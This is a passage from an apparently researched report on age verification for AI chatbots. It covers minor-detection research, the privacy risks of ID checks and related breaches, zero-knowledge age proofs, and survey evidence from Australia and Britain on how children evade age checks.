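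There is not much published research on detecting minors from chats alone. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested it on 8,328 software-generated conversations in Chinese. About half showed users seeking emotional support and were based on anonymised posts from a Chinese help forum. The others showed users asking about things they were studying and were based on 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses or examinations.

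The researchers deliberately made the final test hard. In the dialogues they used for training, speakers gave plain clues to their stage of life. In the 1,665 test dialogues, half of them by minors, nobody stated an age or a school year, so the software had to infer the speaker's age. The researchers also chose many adults who would be hard to tell from minors, such as university students with problems that a teenager might have.

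They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without retraining it and built a set of instructions and checks around it, which they call a harness. The model had to quote the words that supported its conclusion and attribute each clue to the speaker or to someone else. It also received up to three similar training dialogues for comparison. A second model then analyzed the errors and proposed 25 changes to the instructions. The program kept a change only if performance on a separate set of dialogues did not fall, which left 11.

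The table compares this system with four alternatives. Zhang and colleagues report the share of minors caught and the share of flags that were correct, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| System | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults among flagged users if 10% are minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-RoBERTa, a small language model trained on the dialogues | 64% | 31% | 81% |
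| Aegis-Guard, a safety filter trained on the dialogues | 53% | 6% | 51% |
| Aegis-Guard with the harness | 73% | 12% | 61% |
| Gemini with one detailed instruction | 88% | 18% | 65% |
| Gemini with the harness | 90% | 6% | 38% |

The harness helped Gemini mainly by reducing the share of adults it flagged as minors from 18% to 6%, while the share of minors it caught hardly changed. The final rates are close to those assumed in the worked example. In the test, 94% of the system's flags were correct, but half the speakers were minors. On a service where 10% of users were minors, only about 62% of flags would be correct.

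When the evidence was insufficient, the system classed the speaker as an adult, the opposite of OpenAI's stated default. Zhang and colleagues stress that this does not verify that the speaker is an adult. A company that wanted to protect more children could instead ask the user a question or apply the restricted mode, but this would produce more false rejects.

The study also tested whether software could tell when to infer someone's age, because profiling everyone who mentions a school would be intrusive. On 192 test requests, the best version recognised 86% of the cases that called for an age estimate. If a service ran this step first and the errors in the two steps were independent, it would catch about 77% of minors (0.86 × 0.90) instead of 90%.

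### Fifty human readers

To see how hard the task is for people, the researchers gave 50 adults aged 20 to 30 the same 40 dialogues, most of them chosen to be difficult. On average, the readers judged 72.6% correctly. They got 83% of the easy dialogues right but only 55% of the borderline ones, little better than chance. When they reported the highest confidence, they were still wrong about a fifth of the time.

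The software did worse than the average reader. It averaged 67.5% over three runs (60%, 65% and 77.5%), although it had scored 92% on the full test. The readers' majority vote did better than either, with 87% correct, excluding two dialogues on which they split 25 to 25. The speakers in both of those dialogues were minors.

Forty dialogues are too few to rank people against software with much confidence, and the best run was not statistically distinguishable from the majority vote. The difference between runs may be more useful. The system processed the same conversations three times, using separately developed versions of its instructions, and the best and worst runs differed by seven dialogues out of 40. A borderline user could therefore be classified as an adult one month and a minor the next because the company had revised the instructions.

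### Invented teenagers

The researchers acknowledge that testing on synthetic conversations doesn't show how well the system would work on a real platform. There are several reasons to expect it to do worse there.

The half of the data about studying was labelled by source material. A dialogue based on a school textbook counted as a minor's, and one based on a university course or professional examination as an adult's. These labels don't always fit real users, since parents check their children's algebra and adults go back to finish school. The legal cutoff is also the 18th birthday, which many American students reach during their last year of high school, so software that correctly recognised every high-school senior from their conversations would still misclassify many of them.

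A language model asked to write like a 15-year-old will probably mention exams, strict parents and a quarrel with a friend. The software that then estimates age from the dialogue was trained on similar text, so it may be detecting a shared stereotype. Real teenagers often don't give such clues. Most of those in Pew's survey used chatbots to look things up or get help with schoolwork, and a request to summarise a chapter could come from someone of any age. Teenagers who most want the adult version can also avoid mentioning school.

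Common Sense Media's test had a similar weakness, since adults played the children. Both studies therefore measure how software responds to imitations of minors. Zhang and colleagues' software caught 90% of them, and OpenAI's caught none. The systems and the languages differed, and Zhang and colleagues' software had only the text, while OpenAI's had an account that listed an adult's age, which may have outweighed a week of contrary evidence.

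Better evidence would require conversations from people whose ages have been verified. Companies already have some, but mostly from adults who had a reason to appeal. A random sample of users, including minors taking part with their parents' permission, would be much more informative but much harder to collect.

Zhang and colleagues advise against using such a prediction alone to trigger "high-stakes automated actions", and want human review and a way to correct mistakes in uncertain cases. By that standard, the consequences of a flag matter as much as its accuracy. OpenAI's teenage version leaves most of ChatGPT available to an adult it has misjudged, so a fallible prediction may be tolerable as long as the appeal works. Character.AI removes flagged users' access to open-ended chats, the main reason to use the service, and a misjudged adult must pass a selfie or ID check to get it back.

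## What do age checks reveal, and can they be made private?

When an adult sends a selfie or passport because a chatbot company mistook them for a minor, the privacy risk depends on who receives the information, how long they keep it and what other data they can combine it with.

### Who learns what

The table shows the usual flow of information. Individual services differ.

| Method | The chatbot company learns | The checking company learns | The ID issuer or record holder learns |
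|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The date of birth the user typed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Uploaded document | A date of birth, or that the user is an adult | Everything on the document, and usually the user's face | Usually nothing |
| Confirmation by a bank or mobile operator | That the user is an adult | Which bank or operator the user has | That the customer is proving their age, and perhaps to whom |
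| Face scan on the checking company's servers | An estimated age, or a pass or fail | The user's face | Nothing |
| Face scan on the user's phone | An estimated age, or a pass or fail | At most the result | Nothing |
| Email lookup | A pass or fail | The address and the records linked to it | Usually nothing |
| Age inference | An estimate based on data it already has | Usually nothing | Nothing |
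| Zero-knowledge proof | That the user is over 18 | Nothing | Nothing about the visit |

ChatGPT's appeals follow the second and fourth rows. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of the check, according to OpenAI. OpenAI never receives the pictures, but it receives and stores a date of birth or an estimated age. Users may cover the ID number before photographing the document, but must leave their name, photograph and date of birth visible.

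A date of birth reveals much more than the fact that someone is over 18. An 80-year span contains about 29,000 birth dates, so in a city of 100,000 people, only three or four share each date on average. If a user has also told the chatbot their city, sex and job, the date may be enough to identify them.

An adult may also have to deal with more than one checking company. In Italy, OpenAI requires age checks and deactivates the accounts of people who miss the deadline. They can get back in through Stripe, a payments company, but according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, this does not change the account's age status. An adult who also wants to leave the teenage version must then go through Persona.

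### Proof of identity next to private conversations

A stolen driving licence can be used for fraud whichever service its owner showed it to. If that service was a chatbot, the licence could also link the owner's name to months of conversation about an illness, an affair or a crime. Many users have already given the chatbot company an email address, a phone number or a payment card, so an age check adds little to what the company could find out about them. The check matters more to people who opened a free account under a pseudonym.

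Persona has the documents and OpenAI has the conversations, so a thief who broke into one company would not automatically get both. To match them, the thief would need a detail found in both sets of records, such as an account number or email address. The chat service Discord now says in its help pages that its vendors cannot connect users' information to their Discord accounts. Other services could do the same, but a court order served on both the service and its vendor might still connect the records if either kept information linking them. Anthropic, which uses Persona to check identities rather than ages, says that it does not train its models on the data, and that the data stays between the user, Persona and Anthropic unless valid legal process requires otherwise.

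Age inference does not require anyone to upload anything, but it profiles every user. No new party sees the conversations, because the company already has them, but the company uses them for a purpose the user did not choose and records an estimate of the user's age. According to PiunikaWeb, Character.AI also uses unspecified "third-party signals", so inference can involve data from outside the company.

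A ChatGPT user who objects to the profiling can end it by passing Persona's age check, but this requires showing their face or a document, which inferring age was supposed to make unnecessary. They can also email OpenAI to object.

### The Discord breach

Discord disclosed on 3 October 2025 that attackers had broken into the systems of a customer support contractor. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) identified the contractor as 5CA and said that about 70,000 users might have had photographs of their government IDs exposed. 5CA had used the photographs to review appeals about age. The attackers, who wanted a ransom from Discord, claimed to have more than two million photographs, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

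Discord's poor choice of where to put the IDs caused the breach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explains in *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* that Discord had been routing ID uploads through its general support-ticket system. This put the IDs alongside usernames, email addresses, internet addresses and messages to support staff. Discord has since moved to specialist vendors, and it says face estimates now take place entirely on the user's device.

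The people affected had disputed a decision about their age. Each time a check wrongly rejects someone and they appeal, another document can be added to a store like 5CA's, so a less accurate first check increases the privacy risk even if it collects nothing sensitive.

### The 153 million licences

On 31 August 2026 a new user of Exploit, a Russian cybercrime forum, advertised Nexus, a service that sold scans of identity documents. It listed more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. The seller offered the journalist Brian Krebs's licence as a free sample, and Krebs traced the scans for KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

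The scan of Krebs's licence had a timestamp from a day in June 2025 when he flew to the Midwest and rented a car from Hertz. His mother's was stamped within seconds of his, and they had handed their licences to the Hertz clerk together. Krebs also found the licences of nine friends and relatives who had agreed to a search, and all nine had been travelling on or close to the dates on their scans. The security researcher Zach Edwards had not rented a car, but a marijuana dispensary in Las Vegas had scanned his ID. Hertz and the dispensary chain were both listed as customers of IDScan, a Louisiana company.

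The images are the best evidence that the scans came from physical counters. Krebs's record included infrared and ultraviolet pictures of his licence, which IDScan's equipment takes and an ordinary phone camera does not. IDScan confirmed the breach and said in its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) that the breach affected only its VeriScan product and that the intruder had access from 4 April to 2 September 2026.

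None of this reporting connects the stolen scans to an online age check. Critics of online checks have still cited the breach, and Edwards told Krebs that it should strengthen opposition to them. The breach is a fair example of what happens when a company keeps millions of licences, but it doesn't show how often online checkers lose data. It also weakens the usual contrast between websites and shops. A dispensary that scans a licence at the door is checking age in person, and in this case the scan stayed in a company's cloud and was stolen from there.

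The number of victims is uncertain. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, reported that IDScan had given Illinois a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people. The sellers' figure of 153 million may count documents scanned several times, since IDScan says it performs 21 million checks a month and would reach that total in about seven months. But IDScan had not seen all the stolen data and did not explain how it reached its own estimate.

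On 23 November, six members of Congress from both parties wrote to several identity-checking companies about their security. Smalley (2026) also reports in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* that Krebs had by then found more than two dozen such companies that store scanned IDs, often by default. Their customers often have to pay extra to prevent this storage.

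In a less serious lapse, Persona left 2,456 files of its website code open to the public, which researchers found in February 2026. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) describes software that could run 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists. Persona replied that the files came from an isolated test system and exposed no personal data, and that no customer uses all 269 checks. It was still working for OpenAI afterwards, according to Gioino (2026) in Fortune. The files show how much an age-checking company may be equipped to do, but they are not evidence that anyone's documents leaked. AU10TIX, another checking company, did expose users' data, though EFF knew of no access beyond a researcher's demonstration that it was possible.

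### Deleting the evidence

The simplest protection is to delete documents quickly. Suppose a checking company handles 10,000 people a day and deletes each document after seven days. A thief who copies everything once gets 70,000 documents. A thief who stays for 151 days, as long as the intruder had access to IDScan, also gets everything that arrives in that time, for a total of about 1.6 million documents (10,000 × (7 + 151)). If the company kept documents for three years, the second thief would get about 12.5 million. Prompt deletion prevents most of that loss by removing the backlog, but it cannot protect documents that arrive while the thief has access.

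Users have to trust that the deletion happens, because they cannot check it. They also have to find out whose policy applies. Malwarebytes reports that Persona can keep some data for up to three years. Persona says its customers control when it deletes data, and it notes in its *FAQ* for Reddit users that the details vary by customer. A person who has read OpenAI's seven-day promise therefore doesn't know when Persona deletes data for other customers.

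New York's chatbot law may force companies to change these practices, because it generally requires operators to delete age-check information immediately. Deleting it after seven days is hard to describe as immediate, and storing an exact date of birth may also break the rule. A company presumably may keep the conclusion that a user is an adult, since otherwise it would have to repeat the check at every visit.

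### Children's data and the FTC

An age check also collects information from the children it is meant to find. The 1998 Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which is still in force, unlike the similarly named COPA, requires many online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. A company that asks everyone for a selfie will photograph some 11-year-olds before it knows it needed their parents' consent. Lueks and colleagues describe the same circular problem in European law, where a checking service has to know a person's age to decide whether it needs a parent's consent to check that age.

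The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, addressed this in a policy statement in February 2026. It said it would not act against general-audience services that collect personal information without parental consent solely to determine a user's age. To qualify, a service must use the information for nothing else, delete it promptly, tell users clearly what it is doing and keep the data secure. It may share the data only with companies that can protect it, and must choose a method likely to give reasonably accurate results. The FTC also said it would review the COPPA rule.

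This removes an obstacle for companies, but it is only a promise about enforcement, which the commission can withdraw. The statement also does not bind state attorneys general, who can enforce COPPA too. Some of them are already suing OpenAI over children's data.

The statement suits selfies and documents better than age inference. A chatbot company collects conversations in order to answer them, so it would struggle to claim it collected them solely to determine age. If its software classifies a user as 11, the company may then have the knowledge that triggers COPPA's duties for everything the child has typed.

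### A checker that does not know who is asking

Lueks and colleagues distinguish how a person's age is established from how the result reaches the website. A face scan or a passport check can be much more private if the checking company never learns which site the result is for.

In one version of this design, the website gives the user's browser a random number. The user takes the number to a checking company, which verifies their age and returns the number with a digital signature and the words "over 18". The browser passes this to the website, which checks that the signature is genuine. The website doesn't learn the user's name, and the checking company doesn't learn which site the user is visiting. France's media regulator requires pornographic sites to offer at least one method of this kind.

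The same random number appears in both companies' records, so the user has to trust the companies not to match them. A court could order them to do so, or a thief with both databases could match the records. Cryptographers can hide the number from the checking company, but the times at which the two companies handled the request may still identify the user. The design also leaves the user's documents with the checking company and doesn't help people who have no documents.

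### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof avoids these problems by convincing the website that a fact is true without showing it the evidence. A small example, based on a method by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, shows how. Maria wants to prove that she knows a secret number, 7. Her public number is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ (128) is divided by 23. With numbers this small, anyone could work backwards from 13 to 7, but no known computer could do so with numbers hundreds of digits long.

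1. Maria picks a random number, 4, and sends the remainder of 2⁴ divided by 23, which is 16.
2. The website replies with a random challenge, 5.
3. Maria adds her random number to the challenge times her secret: 4 + 5 × 7 = 39. She sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 6. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so this does not affect the check.)
4. The website checks that 2⁶ and 16 × 13⁵ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 18, so it accepts.

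Someone who did not know the secret could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The chance of that is one in 11 here and negligible with the much larger numbers used in practice. The website learns nothing about the secret, because it could have produced a matching set of numbers itself by choosing 5 and 6 first and then calculating the opening number that fits them.

A digital ID wallet, an app that stores official documents on a phone, can prove a more complicated statement in a broadly similar way. Suppose Maria, born on 14 March 1999, wants to use the adult version of a chatbot on 5 December 2026.

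1. Some time earlier, a government agency confirmed her identity and put a credential on her phone. It contains her date of birth and a code tied to a key locked in the phone's security chip, and the agency has signed it digitally.
2. The chatbot company asks for proof that she was born on or before 5 December 2008, and sends a random number that it will use only once.
3. Her phone displays the request, and she approves it with her fingerprint.
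4. The phone calculates a proof of four things: it has a credential with the agency's valid signature, the date of birth in it is early enough, the credential has not expired, and the key in the chip has signed this particular random number.
5. The company checks the proof against the agency's public key and lets her in.

The company learns that someone with a credential from that agency is over 18, but not her name or date of birth. The agency takes no part in the exchange, so it does not learn that she uses a chatbot. Her phone makes a new proof each time, so two websites cannot tell from the proofs that the same person visited both.

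Maria still has to trust the wallet's maker not to record her requests and the chatbot company not to ask for her name, which many wallets can also supply. The proof keeps her identity document out of her account, but the account isn't anonymous, because the proof doesn't hide her email address, her payment card or anything she types.

### What people can use now

The European Union is the furthest along. On 15 April 2026 its leaders declared an age-check app technically ready, and The Next Web's *The EU says its age verification app is ready* (2026) described it as open-source software that uses zero-knowledge proofs. Two weeks later, the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that member states make the app available by the end of the year, either separately or inside their national digital ID wallets (*Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app*, 2026). Biometric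 Update listed France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland as closest to introducing it.

For now, the app proves that a user is 18 or over, for things like pornography, gambling and alcohol (Ververis, 2026, *O que é preciso saber sobre a App de Verificação de idade*). A proposed EU law, also called the KIDS Act but unrelated to the American bill, would extend age checks to AI services and make the wallets the long-term way to pass them, according to Burt (2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*).

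Countries can adapt the EU's app, so its privacy may vary. The first specification, from 2025, relied on batches of signed "over 18" tokens, each meant for one use, with zero-knowledge proofs as an addition. The tokens stop two websites from matching a visitor, but an issuer that kept copies could recognise a token if a website handed it over. European data protection law helps explain why the EU built the app. Lueks and colleagues write that the law pushes designers toward pseudonymous tokens and one-off estimates, and away from central databases of documents. The United States has no general federal privacy law that does the same.

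Use is patchier in the United States, where only some states issue digital driving licences. Google added zero-knowledge proofs of age to its wallet in 2025 and published the code. Apple and Google also let people create a digital ID from a US passport, but this does not help people who have neither document. About one adult in ten has no smartphone, and others have phones that are too old to have the required security chip or that run software a wallet does not accept. Rescorla and Cooper warn that measures to prevent tampering with on-device age checks could limit a service to people with approved devices.

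### A signal from the phone

California has chosen a much simpler approach. AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires phone and computer operating systems to pass on the user's age bracket.

When someone sets up a device, the operating system must ask the account holder for the user's age or date of birth. It sorts the user into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over. An app's developer must request the bracket when a user downloads and opens the app, and the operating system must send no more information than necessary. For devices set up before 2027, the deadline is July 2027. Adam's Law requires companion chatbots to try this age signal first.

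AB 1043 moves self-declaration from the app to the phone, and nobody verifies the age the account holder enters. It requires no document or face scan, so it doesn't exclude people who lack ID. Parents who set up a child's phone have a reason to enter the right age and will often do so. Texas's app store law, SB 2420, goes further by requiring verification.

Nearly everyone loses a little privacy. Apple and Google mostly know their users' ages already, but under AB 1043 the developer of a torch or puzzle app also learns that a particular user is under 13. With a zero-knowledge proof, the user approves each request, but a device sends its age signal whenever an app asks, so children's privacy depends on developers obeying the law's limits on using and sharing the signal.

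The law treats a developer that receives the signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. A company with clear and convincing evidence that the signal is wrong must use that evidence instead. A chatbot company may often have such evidence, for example when a user with an adult's signal writes that she is 13. This gives companies a reason to search conversations for clues to age, so the law could encourage profiling even though it requires very little data collection. The signal covers apps, so someone who opens ChatGPT in a web browser will probably not send one. Newsom's recent revision of California's age-checking requirements may change some of these details.

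### Is any method safe?

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks better technology will not fix age-check laws. In a 2025 law review article, he calls them "segregate-and-suppress" laws because publishers must sort readers by age before they can restrict what minors can see. He argues that this sorting exposes everyone, including the children it is meant to protect, to privacy and security risks. He says it also deters readers who would otherwise have gone straight to the material, even if no one misuses their data.

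Rescorla and Cooper are more hopeful, and asked New York to require zero-knowledge proofs once phone operating systems widely support them. The European Commission promises that users of its age-check app will browse "in full privacy".

Age proofs address the strongest part of Goldman's case, the risk that licence scans will be stolen. If 5CA and IDScan had received only proofs, they would have had no comparable data to lose. The Commission's promise is still too strong for chatbots, because the company keeps the account details and the conversation.

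Cryptographic proofs of age do less to keep age checks from deterring users. People asked to prove their age may not be able to tell a careful system from one that stores passports, and cautious people may refuse both. However much weight a court gives to the lost anonymity, better cryptography will reduce this deterrence only if people understand and believe what the software does.

These proofs also do little for people who cannot get a credential. A 19-year-old with no ID would still have to use a face scan or an email lookup, the checks most likely to refuse people of that age, and would give up more information than an adult with a passport and a new phone. A law that required proofs as one option among several would protect most adults well, but people with the fewest documents would still face the most intrusive checks.

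For ChatGPT users the choice is still theoretical, because OpenAI does not list such a proof among the ways to leave the teenage version.

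## Do the checks keep minors out?

An age check can do well in tests and still fail in use, because children lie about their age, avoid the check or never encounter it. Australia and the United Kingdom have required checks nationwide since 2025, and regulators and researchers have measured how many children still get in. Most of their evidence concerns social media, pornography and dating apps, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy.

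### Australia's social media ban

Since 10 December 2025, social media companies in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. The ban covers only accounts, and some platforms let people watch without logging in.

Companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and over 300,000 more by early March, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Meta alone counted 1,536,000 such accounts on Facebook and Instagram in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, and the totals include duplicate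 and unused accounts.

Surveys are a better guide to how many children lost access. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator eSafety questioned the same 803 children just before the ban and again three months into it. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes an independent study in the journal *JAMA Pediatrics*, and AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) covers a commercial survey by the data company Pureprofile.

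| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| eSafety, January to February 2026 | 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 | Children with an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3% |
| eSafety, March to April 2026 | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | Children with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% |
| *JAMA Pediatrics* study, July 2026 | 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 | 77% had kept or created an account |
| Pureprofile, published June 2026 | Under-16s | 78% still used social media |

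Parents reported the biggest fall, but they may not know whether their children still use social media. In eSafety's survey of children, a third of parents whose children had recently used social media were unaware of it, up from 23% before the ban.

That survey has the strongest design of the four because it followed the same children. About 71% of those who had an account at the start still had at least one three months later. The share who had used any of the banned platforms in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The survey had no comparison group, and its first round ran into the summer holidays while the second did not, so small changes may reflect the time of year.

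The regulator also asked the 357 children who still had accounts how they had kept them, and allowed more than one answer. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% said their account listed an age of 16 or over. Only 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Many of the failures therefore happened before any check took place.

The checks that did take place were not reliable either. In Pureprofile's survey, 31% of children had done a face scan, and nearly half of those said they had passed as older than 16. Some may have needed several tries, since eSafety found that some platforms let children repeat the same check until they got the result they wanted. In March, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

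New York's chatbot law will probably avoid the most common failure in Australia, where many accounts stayed open until the platform suspected the holder was underage. The New York law withholds the restricted features until the user passes a check.

### Britain's age checks

Since July 2025, British rules have required services that allow pornography, or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use highly effective age checks to keep it from children. Between July and December, people completed 69 million checks on 32 services, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

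Pornographic sites usually run the check before showing any explicit material, and the evidence there is more encouraging. Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a four-week period, 8% of them visited a pornographic site, and half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Most visits (87%) lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests many children met a check and left.

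Five of the children had also visited such sites in an earlier round of tracking, before the rules took effect. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to 8. But four of the five visited more pornographic sites than before. One 14-year-old boy who had used only Pornhub in the first round went to 25 different sites in the second. Five children are too few to estimate how common these changes are.

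Visitor numbers for the whole population show a similar pattern. Ofcom examined 58 pornographic sites and found that traffic fell sharply at those that introduced checks in July 2025. Traffic to the 17 sites without checks held steady overall, but it grew at ten of them, and one went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000. American studies cited by Ofcom also found that users moved to sites without checks after state laws took effect. It is unclear from the British data how many of the lost visitors stopped visiting pornographic sites, since some may have gone to sites outside the sample or hidden their location.

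Age checks are mainly missing from small sites. About 90% of the busier sites have them, compared with 25% or fewer of the least visited. Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since added checks or blocked British visitors. But the number of top-100 sites that check ages has been falling since January 2026, because sites without checks have been moving up the list.

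Checking every user does not keep minors out if the check is weak. Four dating services that Ofcom examined scanned users' faces before letting them in, but several did not use a padded threshold. Two had no liveness detection, which tests whether the camera is facing a live person or a picture. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the rules began. The December figure comes from only 118 teenagers, so it cannot rule out a fall of several points. The services have since started to improve their checks.

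Four of the social media services in Ofcom's study used age inference, the same kind of method as OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT. Ofcom compared the number of users each service treated as children with its own estimate of how many children used the service. In some cases the service's figure was consistently lower, and Ofcom concluded that some services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users. Part of the gap may come from children who were not logged in. Ofcom now wants companies to replace or supplement age inference unless they can prove that it works.

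### How children get past a check

Estimates of how many children evade age checks differ widely. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), which the British government commissioned, found that 39% of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 had got round an age check at least once. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports an Ofcom figure of 5%. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as a check. BMG Research included tick boxes and date-of-birth screens, and most of the evasion it found involved them.

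The methods fall into a few broad kinds:

- **False ages.** Giving a false date of birth was the most common way of pretending to be older.
- **Borrowed accounts and documents.** Of the children who got past a check by posing as someone older, 11% had used a parent's or relative's ID. That is about 3% of all children. In Australia, 11% of those who kept accounts said a parent had helped them.
- **Altered images and disguises.** About 6% of the same British group had used these.
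- **Apparent location.** A virtual private network (VPN) can make a device seem to be in another country. Of all the British children, 10% had used a setting or tool of this kind to get round a check.
- **Other services.** More than half (53%) had deliberately chosen a site, app or game because it had no check or an easy one.

New York requires a certified method to detect 98% of attempts to trick it, but this does nothing about children who never take the check.

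VPNs are the most discussed way around the checks, but children mostly use them for other reasons. BMG Research found that 26% of children had used one, most commonly to keep their online activity private. Of those, 43% said a parent paid for it. Daily use of VPN apps in Britain doubled to around 1.5 million people after the rules began, then fell to 900,000 by November 2025. It is unclear whether children or adults caused the rise.

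Faking a location could matter more under an American state law, because a user need only appear to be in another state. A company that runs the same checks everywhere removes the incentive to do this.

Evasion also rises with age. In Britain, 28% of 11- and 12-year-olds had got round a check, compared with 43% of older children. Lueks and colleagues explain that under European Union guidelines, a method's resistance to evasion is judged against the abilities of the minors it is meant to stop.

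### What is different about chatbots

When Character.AI closed open-ended chats to minors, teenagers could still ask a general assistant to take on a character's name and manner. A law that covers only services sold as companions would not apply to these assistants, which is one reason New York's wider definition matters. General assistants are not necessarily worse for teenagers. ChatGPT's teenage version, for example, limits romantic role-play, though only for users whom the system recognises as teenagers.

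The Australian and British studies cannot show where Character.AI's teenage users went, because they evaluate restrictions on other kinds of service. eSafety's survey, which comes closest, found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions after the social media ban. This is some evidence that children barred from social media don't turn to chatbots instead, but most of the children had not actually been barred.

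Age checks are harder to apply to open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can download a copy and run it on a personal computer. The user then needs no account, and no company sees the conversation. Laws such as New York's impose duties on chatbot operators, but a 16-year-old who runs a model at home has no operator to check their age. A state could regulate the site that distributes the weights, but people can share copies with each other.

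Running a model at home takes a suitable computer and some technical confidence, so younger children are more likely to use a small website or app that someone else has built on an open-weight model. These services have operators, but enforcing the law against many small operators is difficult, as Ofcom has found with pornographic sites. Texas's app store law would cover some of the apps, but not the websites.

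Each child who leaves Snapchat because of a social media ban also makes it easier for others to do without, since much of the app's appeal is that their friends are on it. In Australia, the share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%. Chatbot restrictions lack this advantage, because a companion chatbot is just as appealing to a child whose classmates have all stopped using it.

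### Has any restriction reduced harm?

Neither country has yet shown that its restrictions made children healthier. eSafety measured sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and wellbeing, and found no change after three months. About 65% of the children said the ban had had no impact on them. The regulator says that it is too early to judge the policy and that platforms had not yet implemented it properly. Most account holders still had an account, so the ban could hardly have had much effect on their health.

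Before the rules, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds in Britain remembered seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks. Afterward, 73% did, which Ofcom treats as little change. The share who had seen something that upset or scared them fell from 29% to 24%. These figures rely on children's memories, and changes to moderation and recommendations may have affected them as much as age checks did.

An age check that a 17-year-old can defeat may still stop a 10-year-old from stumbling on the content behind it. Ofcom's tracking suggests that many 8- to 14-year-olds left when they met a check, and the youngest children in BMG Research's survey were the least likely to get past one.

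Opponents argue that barriers push minors toward worse services and make them more secretive. Paige Collings argues on Techdirt that the British rules have already done more harm to young people, and cites research finding that Australia's ban keeps teenagers from the news. The fall in parents' awareness in Australia fits the concern about secrecy, though some parents may have assumed that their children had obeyed. Among children in Britain who had got round a check, 64% of VPN users saw harmful content afterwards, compared with 43% of the others, though some of them were probably looking for it.

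Age checks can stop some minors and push others to worse services. Whether total harm falls depends on how many children move and how much worse their new service is. Suppose a check turns away 100 minors, of whom 60 give up and 40 move to a service without checks. Total harm falls if the new service is less than two and a half times as harmful to each child as the old one (100 ÷ 40). In Ofcom's tracking, about half of the children who visited pornographic sites reached one that was open to them. If all of the children would otherwise have used the large sites, total harm would fall only if the open sites were less than about twice as harmful to each child.

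Minors who move to another chatbot could end up with a much worse one. An unregulated companion may have no filter for sexual content and no procedure for users who talk about suicide, and parents have no linked account that could alert them to a crisis. The number who move probably depends on what they lose. A teenager who can still use ChatGPT for homework and conversation has less reason to look elsewhere than one who has no access, so excluding minors outright, as the GUARD Act would, is more likely to push them to other services.

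## Would a chatbot law that requires age checks survive in court?

As of early December 2026, no company or trade group appears to have sued over a chatbot-specific law, and no court appears to have ruled on one. New York's Article 48 is the broadest of the enacted laws. Its survival in court will depend largely on whether judges see its restrictions on 12 features as rules about what a chatbot may say or about how companies build it.

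Trade groups have sued over related laws first. Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, reports that NetChoice has sued to block the SAFE for Kids Act, from which Article 48 takes its age-check methods. If NetChoice won, chatbot companies would probably still have to check ages, because Article 48's own requirement of a reasonable method would still apply. Only the numerical limits on false accepts would disappear. xAI has challenged Colorado's general AI law, SB 24-205, with NetChoice's approval, but that law is not about chatbots or minors.

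Challengers to Article 48 could quote Governor Hochul's own concerns about another AI bill. On 20 November, three weeks after signing Article 48, she vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI systems warn users that their output may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports her concern that a notice on every system might "present constitutional and pragmatic challenges", particularly for artistic work that isn't meant to be factual. Article 48 also covers nearly every general chatbot and restricts fiction.

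### The case for the laws

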